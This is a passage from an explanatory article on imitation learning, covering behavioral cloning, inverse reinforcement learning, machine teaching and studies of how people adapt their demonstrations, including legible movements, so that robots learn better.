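# How people change their behavior so that machines can imitate them

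## How machines learn by copying people, and why copying fails

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of someone doing it. The person is the *demonstrator* and the program is the *learner*. The learner learns a *policy*, a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the learner observes.

Someone who just wants coffee takes the shortest way to a full cup. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is an inefficient way to teach a robot that learns by copying, because the robot never finds out where the backup supplies are or what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the heating plate. A person with the robot in mind would stop to show these things, and the coffee would take longer. People demonstrating a task choose their actions for the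 result, as they normally would, but also for the effect on the learner. A demonstration that differs, for this reason, from how the person would otherwise do the task is an *adapted demonstration*.

Imitation is common in machine learning. In *How common is imitation?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) noted that translation systems copy human translators and object recognition systems copy the people who label the pictures, though few people think of this as imitation. Robotics uses imitation openly and on a large scale. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 hours of recordings, covering more than 20,000 tasks, that human operators made for robots to learn from.

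### Copying actions and inferring goals

Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University taught a converted Chevrolet van to steer by having a person drive it. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how the system, ALVINN, recorded the camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. After about five minutes of driving at walking pace, the network could produce its own steering direction from an image, and it went on to drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

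This is *behavioral cloning*: training a policy to output the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. One standard way to do it, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze, is to choose the policy that minimizes

$$\sum_i \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is what the learner observed at moment $i$, $a_i$ is what the demonstrator did, and $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action. If the driver steered slightly left and the policy gave that a probability of one half, the penalty for the moment is about 0.7. If the policy gave it one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. Training adjusts the network until the total is as low as it will go. Nothing in the sum refers to staying on the road. The network stays on the road only insofar as the driver did and the copy is good.

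*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses the same recording to work out what the driver was after. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a numerical score for what happens, and the program searches for behavior that scores well. IRL runs the other way, from behavior to reward. It needs an assumption about how the two are connected, and a common one is that people choose well but with some noise:

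$$P(\text{path} \mid R) \propto e^{\lambda R(\text{path})}$$

Here $R(\text{path})$ is the total reward of a path, and $\lambda$ is the person's reliability in the learner's model. A $\lambda$ of zero means the person chooses at random, and a very high $\lambda$ means the person almost never errs.

Suppose the driver can keep to the middle of the road or run along its edge, and the learner must infer which of two goals the driver has. Under "stay in the middle", the middle path has a reward of 2 and the edge path 0. Under "just get there", both paths have a reward of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives the middle path a probability of 0.88 under the first goal and 0.5 under the second. If the learner starts by giving the two goals equal probability, one drive down the middle raises the probability of "stay in the middle" to 64%, and ten such drives raise it above 99%. The learner can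 then plan its own path for that goal, including on roads very different from those in the recordings.

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that the demonstrator acts as though no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way can lead to a worse result than demonstrating with the robot in mind. In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. A person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their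 own items and gains about 4 from the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, instead of ones that maximize reward. The proof concerns ideal players, so experiments are needed to show whether real people behave this way.

### How small errors compound

The person driving Pomerleau's van kept to the middle of the road, as good drivers do, so the network had no examples to copy when it drifted towards the edge itself. Pomerleau used software to make 14 more images from each camera image, shifted and rotated as though the van were elsewhere on the road, and to correct the steering direction for each one. The driver could in principle have taught the network to recover by swerving on purpose and steering back, but someone would have had to cut the swerves out of the recording because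 the network would have copied those too.

The general problem is that a policy's own actions determine what it observes next. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard worst case, in which a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator met can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps. The task length is squared because the policy can err at any of the $T$ steps, and after an error it may get all the remaining steps wrong. On a task of 100 steps, a policy that errs once in a thousand decisions would be expected to make 0.1 mistakes per run if mistakes had no after-effects, but 10 in the worst case.

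Their solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner got into, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. With this method, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square, provided that the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same method to language models that carry out long, multi-step tasks. DAgger also changes the human's job from driving to saying how to steer out of positions that a competent driver would never get into.

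How much errors compound depends on the kind of action. When the learner picks from a fixed menu, such as words or chess moves, errors may compound only mildly. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between copy and original that does not include the length of the task. With continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint movements, a policy can be slightly off at every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for such actions the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that settles by itself after a nudge. They built the hard cases on purpose, so the result does not mean that every robot's errors will grow this way.

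Still, the simplest form of behavioral cloning, which predicts one step at a time, does badly in practice. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 0.5% of runs, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks, and that the best of five refinements reached 9.8%. Current systems mostly avoid this by predicting a sequence of actions at once, which is called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues that chunking helps because the later actions in a sequence are based on an earlier observation, from before the robot had drifted very far. A more obvious explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances to err.

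The demonstrator can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behavioral cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently "spread", meaning that they cover the area around the usual path as well as the path itself. An expert who does the task very well but identically every time may therefore be a worse source of demonstrations for cloning than one who varies.

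### Ambiguity, the information gap and the ability gap

Drift happens when the demonstrations leave out situations the machine meets, and more data from those situations will usually reduce it. Copying can also fail because of what the demonstrations contain, even when they cover enough situations.

One such failure is *ambiguity*, where the demonstration fits several goals or rules and the learner picks up the wrong one. Pomerleau trained a network to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The recording was consistent both with following the road and with keeping the ditch on the right, and the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. It drove well in the direction it was trained on, but in the other direction, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other.

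Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. If "keep two meters from the ditch" gives the middle path the same reward as "stay in the middle", repeating the trip can't show which goal the driver has. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, presented three algorithms for recovering a reward from behavior and found that this ambiguity, which they called degeneracy, was a key issue for all three. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add that even perfect information about optimal behavior in one environment is not enough to determine the reward, but demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can be. This suggests that a demonstrator who notices the second possible goal should choose an example where the two goals call for different behavior, in this case by driving the road both ways.

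The second failure is an *information gap*, where the person acts on something the learner cannot observe. A driver hears a siren and pulls over. The camera records only a clear road and a sharp turn to the right, so the network learns that turn as the correct response to a clear road. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the siren is missing from all of them. The Maniformer team describes a similar case in robotics, where an operator closes the gripper based on a side view but the recording contains only a blocked front view. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) notes that demonstrations that were consistent for the operator can look inconsistent to a policy without the operator's cues.

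A demonstrator can avoid this problem by acting only on what the learner can observe, or by bringing the cue into view before acting on it. The *LeRobot documentation*, Hugging Face's guide to its widely used open-source toolkit for robot learning, gives the rule of thumb that the person should be able to do the task by looking only at the camera images. In the Maniformer team's tests, having the robot lean over and look for a hidden block before reaching let it choose the correct arm instead of guessing.

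The third is an *ability gap*, where the learner knows what the person did but cannot do it. Human hands and robot grippers differ in shape, strength and speed, so a robot cannot make some human motions. Its closest match to a behavior may be useless rather than just a bit worse. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines a robot that can stack blocks only slowly but can knock them over just as a person does, so it resembles the person most when it fails. The demonstrator can respond by using slower or simpler movements that the learner can manage, or by steering the robot's own body so that the recording contains only motions it can make. The learner can also make some of the adjustment. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes a robot that estimates from its own experience which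 demonstrated motions are feasible, and learns from more of them as its skill grows.

These remedies can conflict with each other and with doing the task well. Looking before reaching takes time, and a slower, simpler movement may leave out the skill that made the person worth copying. A demonstrator also has to guess which problem the learner has, because driving the dirt road in both directions does not help a network that cannot detect sirens.

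### Why alignment researchers care

Imitation is especially appealing in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want, because a system that faithfully copied a person would do nothing that the person would not do. Christiano sees this as the main safety advantage of such a "copycat". In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply the same reasoning to human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a program that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. In these arguments, the copied behavior is the standard of safety. If people act differently when they know that a machine will copy them, that standard is their adapted behavior, which may be better or worse than their usual behavior.

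## Choosing demonstrations that rule out wrong interpretations

A driver who takes Pomerleau's dirt road in both directions makes the second trip so that the network cannot learn to follow the ditch, though each trip on its own is ordinary driving. Computer scientists study how to choose such examples under the name *machine teaching*. It is the inverse of machine learning, in which a learner looks for the rule behind a set of examples. The teacher already knows the rule and how the learner works, and looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead the learner to that rule.

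### The smallest set of examples

Suppose a machine has to learn the weight above which a parcel counts as heavy. It sees parcels labeled "light" or "heavy" and puts the cutoff somewhere between the heaviest light parcel and the lightest heavy one. *A Computational Teaching Theory*, a set of lecture slides from Wisconsin, compares three ways of supplying the examples. With $n$ random parcels, the error is about $1/n$. If the machine can choose which parcels are labeled, it can halve the remaining gap each time, and the error falls to about $1/2^n$. An error of one in a thousand therefore takes roughly a thousand random parcels or ten chosen by the machine. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs only two parcels, one just below it and one just above.

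Two is the *teaching dimension* of this problem, a measure that goes back to a 1995 paper by Goldman and Kearns. A set of examples $T$ teaches a rule if that rule is the only one, among those the learner considers, that fits every example. For a set $C$ of rules that the learner considers, the teaching dimension is

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min \{\, |T| : T \text{ teaches } c \,\}$$

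This is the number of examples a perfect teacher needs to teach the hardest rule in $C$. It depends strongly on which other rules the learner considers possible. If the learner thinks "heavy" might also mean large or brown, then a small white parcel just below the weight cutoff and a large brown one just above it no longer show which meaning is correct.

Rules with several conditions take more examples. In Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, people taught a robot what a "house" is, using pairs of paper shapes. A house had a pink triangle on top and a square below. Each pair had six features (the color, shape and size of each piece), of which three mattered. The robot kept a list of all the rules that fitted the examples so far. A perfect lesson goes like this:

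- The teacher shows one house. Each of its six features may or may not matter, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ rules.
- The teacher shows another house in which all three irrelevant features are different. Eight rules remain.
- The teacher shows three pairs that are not houses, each of which differs from a house in one relevant feature. Each pair halves the list, to four, two and then one.

The lesson takes five examples. The second house rules out three possibilities at once, whereas a teacher who changed one irrelevant feature at a time would need three houses to rule them out.

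### Teaching a reward by demonstration

A robot learning a task with many steps observes only behavior, without labels. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) extended optimal teaching to this case with an algorithm that picks the most informative demonstrations. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) replaced the algorithm after finding that it often stopped too early.

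Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colors of the squares a robot crosses, and that the learner uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights $w$. Since behavior never fixes the reward completely, the teacher aims for the set of weights under which the right behavior is optimal. Every choice the learner sees narrows the weights down by an inequality:

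$$w \cdot (\mu_a - \mu_b) \ge 0$$

Here $\mu_a$ is how much of each feature the demonstrator can expect to encounter after taking action $a$, and $\mu_b$ is the same quantity for an alternative $b$ that the demonstrator did not choose. The inequality means that $a$ was at least as good as $b$.

For example, suppose the short route to a goal crosses one grey square and one white one, and the detour crosses four white ones. A demonstrator who takes the detour must think that $4w_{\text{white}} \ge w_{\text{white}} + w_{\text{grey}}$. If a white square has a reward of −1, a grey one has a reward of −3 or lower. Now suppose the demonstrator starts from a place where the routes through the grey square and around it are equally long. Avoiding the grey square then shows only that it is no better than a white one, and the two might be equally bad. Both demonstrations perform the same task efficiently,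 but the learner learns more from the first. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six squares, where a single demonstration from the right corner narrows down the reward as much as seeing the whole policy would.

Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two along a flat boundary, and many of the cuts are redundant. The teacher has to find the fewest demonstrations that together make all the remaining cuts, which computer scientists call a set cover problem. Brown and Niekum's algorithm works out the best policy and the cuts that define it, discards the redundant cuts, and generates a demonstration from every possible starting position. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that makes the most cuts still missing.

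They tested it on 20 random grids, each with 81 squares and eight features. The algorithm chose about 17 single-action demonstrations per grid in about a second, and the learner then picked a wrong action in 0.7% of the squares. The older method, which estimated the learner's remaining uncertainty by random sampling, took nearly three hours per grid. It stopped too early, after about eight demonstrations, and the learner picked a wrong action in 19% of the squares.

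These results are for a teacher that makes no mistakes and knows the reward, the features and the learner's method. The teacher adapts only the starting point of each demonstration. From there it does the task as efficiently as it would with nobody watching, whereas a person can also change the path.

### Doing, observing and showing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2016, presents a model of how people choose a path when they want somebody to learn from it. The model has three steps, each using the one before.

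The model begins with *doing*. A person with reward $R$ mostly takes good actions but sometimes errs, as in the noisy-choice assumption of inverse reinforcement learning. The probability of a whole path $j$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

$$P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

Next comes *observing*. Somebody who sees the path, and assumes that the person was simply doing the task, works backwards to the reward with Bayes' rule:

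$$P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j) \propto P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Here $P(R)$ is how likely the observer thought the reward was beforehand, and the observer scales the results so that they add up to one over all the possible rewards. An observer of this kind is a *literal learner*. The last step is *showing*. The demonstrator picks paths according to how strongly they would make a literal learner believe in the true reward:

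$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

This time the scaling makes the probabilities of all the paths add up to one. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how determined the demonstrator is to be clear. When it is zero, the demonstrator picks paths at random, and when it is very high, the demonstrator always picks the clearest one.

In this example, a person is heading for one of two goals, X or Y, and can reach each by two paths. One path to X swings away from Y, and the other passes near Y. The observer starts by thinking both goals are equally likely. The numbers in this table are made up.

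| Path | Doing, if the goal is X | Doing, if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X | Showing X, with $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To X, away from Y | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 64% |
| To X, near Y | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 36% |
| To Y, near X | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | under 0.1% |
| To Y, away from X | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | under 0.1% |

The observer's belief is $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90$ in the first row and $0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80$ in the second. Raising these to the fifth power gives 0.590 and 0.328. The last two rows add almost nothing to the total, so the demonstrator takes the clearer path $0.590 / 0.918$ of the time, or 64%. Someone merely doing the task takes it 45% of the time and the other path to X 40% of the time. With an exponent of 20, the demonstrator would take the clearer path 91% of the time.

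The two paths to X serve the person almost equally well, but they differ in how often somebody heading for Y would take them. Ho and colleagues prove that if path A is at least as likely as path B for a person heading for X, and less likely for a person heading for Y, then A is better evidence for X, and a demonstrator who wants to show X will favor it. The best demonstration of a goal therefore depends on what the other possible goals are, and a demonstrator who has not thought of Y has no reason to prefer either path.

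The showing formula also has no term for effort. The model therefore predicts that when extra steps carry little penalty, people will sometimes go back and forth to repeat a move that indicates their goal. Such a path is a *pedagogic demonstration*, a less efficient path that shows the learner what the goal is.

### What people did when asked to show

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments. In the first, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal they were given. The other half had to show a partner where the goal was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. People could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going up first is clearer, because someone heading for the goal in the lower right corner would also start by going right.

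People who were showing took the clearer route in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing. In principle, the showing group didn't need to, because stepping onto a goal already reveals which one it is. They also swerved more often on the way to the lower right corner, in 0.83 trials compared with 0.26, perhaps to signal that they were heading diagonally for it. The model had not predicted this.

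In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color was either safe or dangerous, and people lost two points for stepping on a dangerous tile. People who were doing the task took efficient routes, which often revealed little about the colors. People who were showing it went out of their way to step on safe colored tiles when plain white ones were available, and they visited a greater variety of them. They also looped back over tiles they had already crossed, revisiting a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the doing group. The showing model fitted their paths better than a model of efficient planning, even when the planning model allowed for detours as random error.

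Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm treated every path as if the person were simply doing the task, but it still recovered the true rewards better from the paths of people who were showing the task. A demonstrator who teaches can therefore help even a learner that treats every demonstration as ordinary behavior. A later section covers whether a learner should also assume that the demonstrator is teaching.

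These experiments have two limits as evidence about machines. The participants believed that another person would learn from them, and the algorithm only received the recordings afterwards. The showing group in the second experiment also earned as many points as the doing group. Safe tiles cost nothing to cross, so a detour over them took time but no money. The result is good evidence that people will change their behavior to be clearer when it costs them no money, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to do so.

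### When clarity has a price

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the framework behind the paperclips and staples example in the previous section, accounts for that loss. It describes a game in which a person and a robot are both scored by the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The rules don't require the person to teach, but teaching raises their score when the robot's later work gains more than the demonstration loses.

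In the paperclip example, we can calculate when this happens. Let a paperclip be worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1 - \theta$. Counting the robot's items, making one of each is worth 51, and making two staples is worth $92(1 - \theta)$. One of each is therefore better than two staples when $\theta$ is above $41/92$, or about 0.45, and by symmetry it is better than two paperclips when $\theta$ is below about 0.55. Someone acting alone would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55, the person's preference is strong enough that the choice they would make alone is also the best demonstration.

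Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a larger test on a grid where some areas had more reward than others. A demonstrator steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted by itself. One kind of demonstrator went for the most reward. The other chose a path $\tau$ that maximized

$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta \;-\; \eta \, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

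The first term is the reward collected on the path. The second is a penalty for misleading the robot, where $\phi(\tau)$ is what the path passes through and $\phi_\theta$ is what the robot would expect to see, on average, from somebody with that reward. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up for clarity.

In one illustrated example, the reward-seeking demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly generated rewards, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations, whether the reward had three features or ten.

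A follow-up varied how reliable the robot assumed the demonstrator to be, and the robot did best at a middle setting. A robot that assumes people act at random learns nothing from them. If it assumes they never err, many different rewards predict exactly the same path, so the demonstrator can't show the robot which one is correct. Allowing for some odd behavior in the robot's model lets the demonstrator use such behavior to communicate.

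The demonstrators in all of these tests were programs. The results show that instructive demonstrations would help such a learner, but not whether people give them.

### How far untrained people fall short

All these methods require the demonstrator to know how the learner learns. People are good at this with other people, even as children. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes studies in which children demonstrated a toy with 20 buttons, only three of which played music. If the learner knew nothing about the toy, the children pressed all 20, since pressing only the three might suggest that every button worked. If the learner already knew that just a few buttons worked, the children pressed only the three that played music.

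People have less information to work with when they teach robots. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, had 31 people teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first laid out photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and marked each one as graspable or not. They then taught the robot by holding up photographs and saying the label for each, using as few photographs as they felt necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but learned nothing, so that every teacher had the same experience.

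As in the parcel problem, two photographs would be enough, one on each side of the cutoff. Participants used about eight on average, and nobody started near the cutoff. Twenty of the 31 began with the most graspable object. Fourteen started from the two extremes and worked inwards, another 14 went along the ruler from one end towards the other, and the remaining three showed only graspable objects. When the experimenters asked why they had not begun at the cutoff, most said they wanted to start with clear examples.

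Khan and colleagues argue that this may be sensible. A toothbrush differs from a building in hundreds of ways besides graspability, and a learner might latch on to any of them. Suppose the learner picks at random among all the rules that still fit. Rules about irrelevant features are no better than guessing. A wide gap between the two graspability examples leaves more graspability rules in play, and so raises the odds that the learner picks one of those, which will at least be partly right. On a scale from 0 to 1 with the cutoff at 0.5, the best first positive example is at

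$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how many irrelevant rules are still open. With none, $a$ is 0.5 and the teacher should start at the boundary, as the teaching dimension suggests. With ten features, $c$ is about 3 and $a$ is 0.94, close to the extreme. As further examples eliminate the irrelevant rules, $c$ shrinks and the best examples move towards the cutoff, which is what people who started from the extremes did. The theory came after the data, though, and Khan and colleagues left its most telling prediction for later work, namely that people would start at the boundary if the objects had no irrelevant features.

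Human teaching is harder to defend in the case of the paper houses, because the perfect lesson there already allows for irrelevant features. Of the 24 people who taught the robot face to face, 22 sensibly began with a house. But only two ever showed a house that ruled out all three irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the non-houses were as informative as they could have been. Most people stopped before the robot had narrowed the possible rules to one. Those who got that far used about twice as many examples as necessary.

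One likely reason is that people teach robots as they would teach a person. In a later study, *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014), participants often changed one feature at a time. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that this would suit a human pupil, who may struggle to track several changes at once, but that it wastes examples on a program that tracks everything. They add that the participants were poor teachers only for the learners in the study, and that the same examples may well have been ideal for another learner.

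This also explains why people look like capable teachers in the work of Ho and colleagues but not in the robot studies. Ho and colleagues compared showing a task with just doing it, and found that people give better demonstrations when they are trying to show. The robot studies found that people fall well short of a perfect teacher for a specific program.

### What guidance adds

If people mostly lack a correct picture of the learner, telling them what it needs should help. Cakmak and Thomaz tested this with 160 people who taught a simulated robot to recognize kinds of faces, such as an angry face, by setting features like the brows and mouth. All of them were offered extra pay for training the best robot with the fewest examples, and half also got plain-language instructions for the perfect lesson. This half was told to show one angry face, then change every feature that doesn't matter and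 show the result as another angry face. Next they were to reverse one feature that does matter, show that face as not angry, and put the feature back, then do the same for each of the other features that matter.

Of the 80 people without the recipe, 17 gave the robot enough examples to identify the concept, and one of them used the minimum number. With the recipe, 41 of 80 succeeded, 17 of them with the minimum. By the time a perfect teacher would have finished, the robot could correctly classify 82% of all faces when taught by people with the recipe and 39% when taught by people without it.

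Nearly half of the guided group still failed. Most of those who reported trouble following the recipe had it with the faces that were not angry, because they lost track of which features they had already changed. Some others made mistakes without noticing. A better interface could solve this memory problem, for instance by keeping earlier examples on the screen. Cakmak and Thomaz also suggest that people could supply the two positive examples and let the robot ask about the remaining features itself.

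For most learners, no one can write down a perfect lesson. Cakmak and Thomaz instead gave teachers a rule of thumb, which was to vary the positive examples and pick examples close to the border with the other class. People who taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals produced a better classifier within the first few examples when they had this advice, though both groups ended up near perfect. But teachers apply even good advice using their own sense of similarity, which may differ from the program's. Some of the guided teachers picked a photograph of a panda as a borderline case. A panda looks a lot like a polar bear to a person, but the program compared only the colors in the pictures, so the panda was not borderline for it.

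Cakmak and Lopes found in a user study that instructions can also help with multi-step tasks. Another approach is to show teachers what the robot has learned so far and let them work out what is missing. Sena and Howard tested this on people with no robotics background in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019). They measured *teaching efficiency*, which is the share of the task the robot can do after the lesson divided by the number of demonstrations.

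In one experiment, 30 people guided a small robot arm by hand through a maze to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. Each person taught under three conditions. In the first, they got no feedback. In the second, after every demonstration they saw a picture of the paths the robot would now take from 140 starting points, with successful paths in green and failures in red. In the third, they saw the same picture and were also told to start anywhere, give further demonstrations within four centimeters of the first until green paths surrounded it, and then work outwards into the area with the most red. Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the picture, and 14% with the picture and the rules. Adding the rules to the picture made no significant difference. Without the picture, people tended to stop too soon.

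A picture like this is harder to draw for a complicated task. In the second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a full-sized robot arm to take unhealthy plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. One group got no feedback during the lesson. Another saw the robot repeat what they had shown it after each demonstration. A third could ask the robot to try any plant they liked. For the fourth group, the robot tried the same five plants, the four in the corners and the one in the middle, after every demonstration.

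Average efficiency was 23.5% in the group that saw the five test plants, and between 12.8% and 15.3% in the others. Watching the robot repeat a demonstration did not help much, because it gives no information about plants the robot has not seen. Choosing their own tests did not help much either, which suggests that novices don't know what to test. The group that saw the five fixed plants could see how far the robot could generalize, and gave only six redundant demonstrations in total, compared with 39 to 54 in the other groups.

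Sena and Howard report improvements of roughly 169% to 180% in the two experiments, but those figures are ratios. Guided teaching was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as efficient, an improvement of 70% to 80%. Efficiency per demonstration also leaves out the time taken by feedback. Each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so five attempts added about two minutes to every demonstration in a lesson of at most 15 minutes. The teachers in that group learned to choose better demonstrations, but they ran out of time or stopped early and gave too few to cover the tray. Across all their lessons, their robots were left unable to handle 827 plants, compared with 485 to 619 in the other groups.

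## Slower and exaggerated movements, and reacting to the robot

The plant nursery workers could improve a lesson by picking different plants. A demonstrator can also change the movement itself, by reaching in a wide arc, slowing down or pausing between steps. Roboticists have a mathematical theory of the wide arc, but they developed it for robots that move in front of people. Most of the evidence on slowing down and pausing comes from experiments that compare how people show a task to adults, infants and robots.

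### Predictable and legible movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) treats predictability and legibility as separate properties that can conflict, so a robot that moves as people expect may not show them what it is doing. A movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement. Similarly, people write a diary in their usual scrawl but take more care over a note that somebody else has to read.

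With one cup on the table, a straight reach is what people would expect, and it makes the goal clear. With two cups side by side, people would still expect a straight reach, but for much of the way the hand could be going for either cup. Swinging the hand out to one side first makes the goal clear sooner but looks a little odd.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derived a formula for what the observer believes partway through. The observer expects efficient movements, and a cost $C$, such as the length of the path, measures how inefficient each one is. Every extra unit of cost makes a path less likely by the same factor, which is the noisy-choice assumption of inverse reinforcement learning with cost in place of reward. To judge a goal $G$, the observer considers all the paths to $G$ that begin the way the hand has begun, and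 asks what share they make up of all the paths to $G$. There are infinitely many such paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each total from its cheapest path alone:

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{-C(\text{path so far}) \,-\, V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\; P(G)$$

Here $S$ is where the hand started, $Q$ is where it is now, $V_G(Q)$ is the minimum cost of getting from there to the goal, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the goals seemed equally likely at first, the comparison depends only on how much closer the hand has come to each one.

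The legibility score is the observer's belief in the true goal $G^*$, averaged over the movement with more weight on the earlier moments:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to time } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

A simple choice for the weight $f(t)$ is the time left until the movement ends.

Suppose two cups stand 40 centimeters in front of a hand, one 6 centimeters left of center and the other 6 centimeters right of center. The hand is reaching for the cup on the right, and each centimeter of its path adds a penalty of one unit. The table compares a straight reach with one that swings out to the right.

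| Distance forward | Straight reach: distance to the right | Belief in the right-hand cup | Wide reach: distance to the right | Belief in the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 0.50 | 0 cm | 0.50 |
| 10 cm | 1.5 cm | 0.64 | 6 cm | 0.91 |
| 20 cm | 3 cm | 0.85 | 8 cm | 0.99 |
| 30 cm | 4.5 cm | 0.99 | 8 cm | over 0.99 |

In the second row, the straight reach has brought the hand to 30.34 centimeters from the right-hand cup and 30.92 from the other. The difference of 0.59 gives a belief of $1/(1 + e^{-0.59})$, or 0.64. On the wide reach, the distances are 30.00 and 32.31, and the belief is already 0.91. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four rows, the straight reach has a legibility of 0.66 and the wide reach 0.77. The wide reach is only 1.6 centimeters longer, but Dragan and Srinivasa define predictability as $e^{-C}$, which makes it a fifth as predictable.

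The computer produces the exaggerated arc by searching for the path with the best score, without anyone telling it to exaggerate. The arc's shape depends on what else is on the table, and it has to be wider when the cups are closer together. If the hand is reaching for the middle of three cups in a row, a straight reach is the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest a different cup.

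The formula ignores the possibility that the hand is going for neither cup. In Dragan and Srinivasa's two-goal example, swinging further out always raises the score. They therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and tested seven limits on 297 people, who watched a dot move and stopped the video when they knew its goal. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then leveled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the path with a limit of 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw the one with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

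### When a person moves and a machine watches

The same inference applies to a human demonstrator. An inverse reinforcement learning program that assumes efficient movement would also identify the cup sooner from the wide reach.

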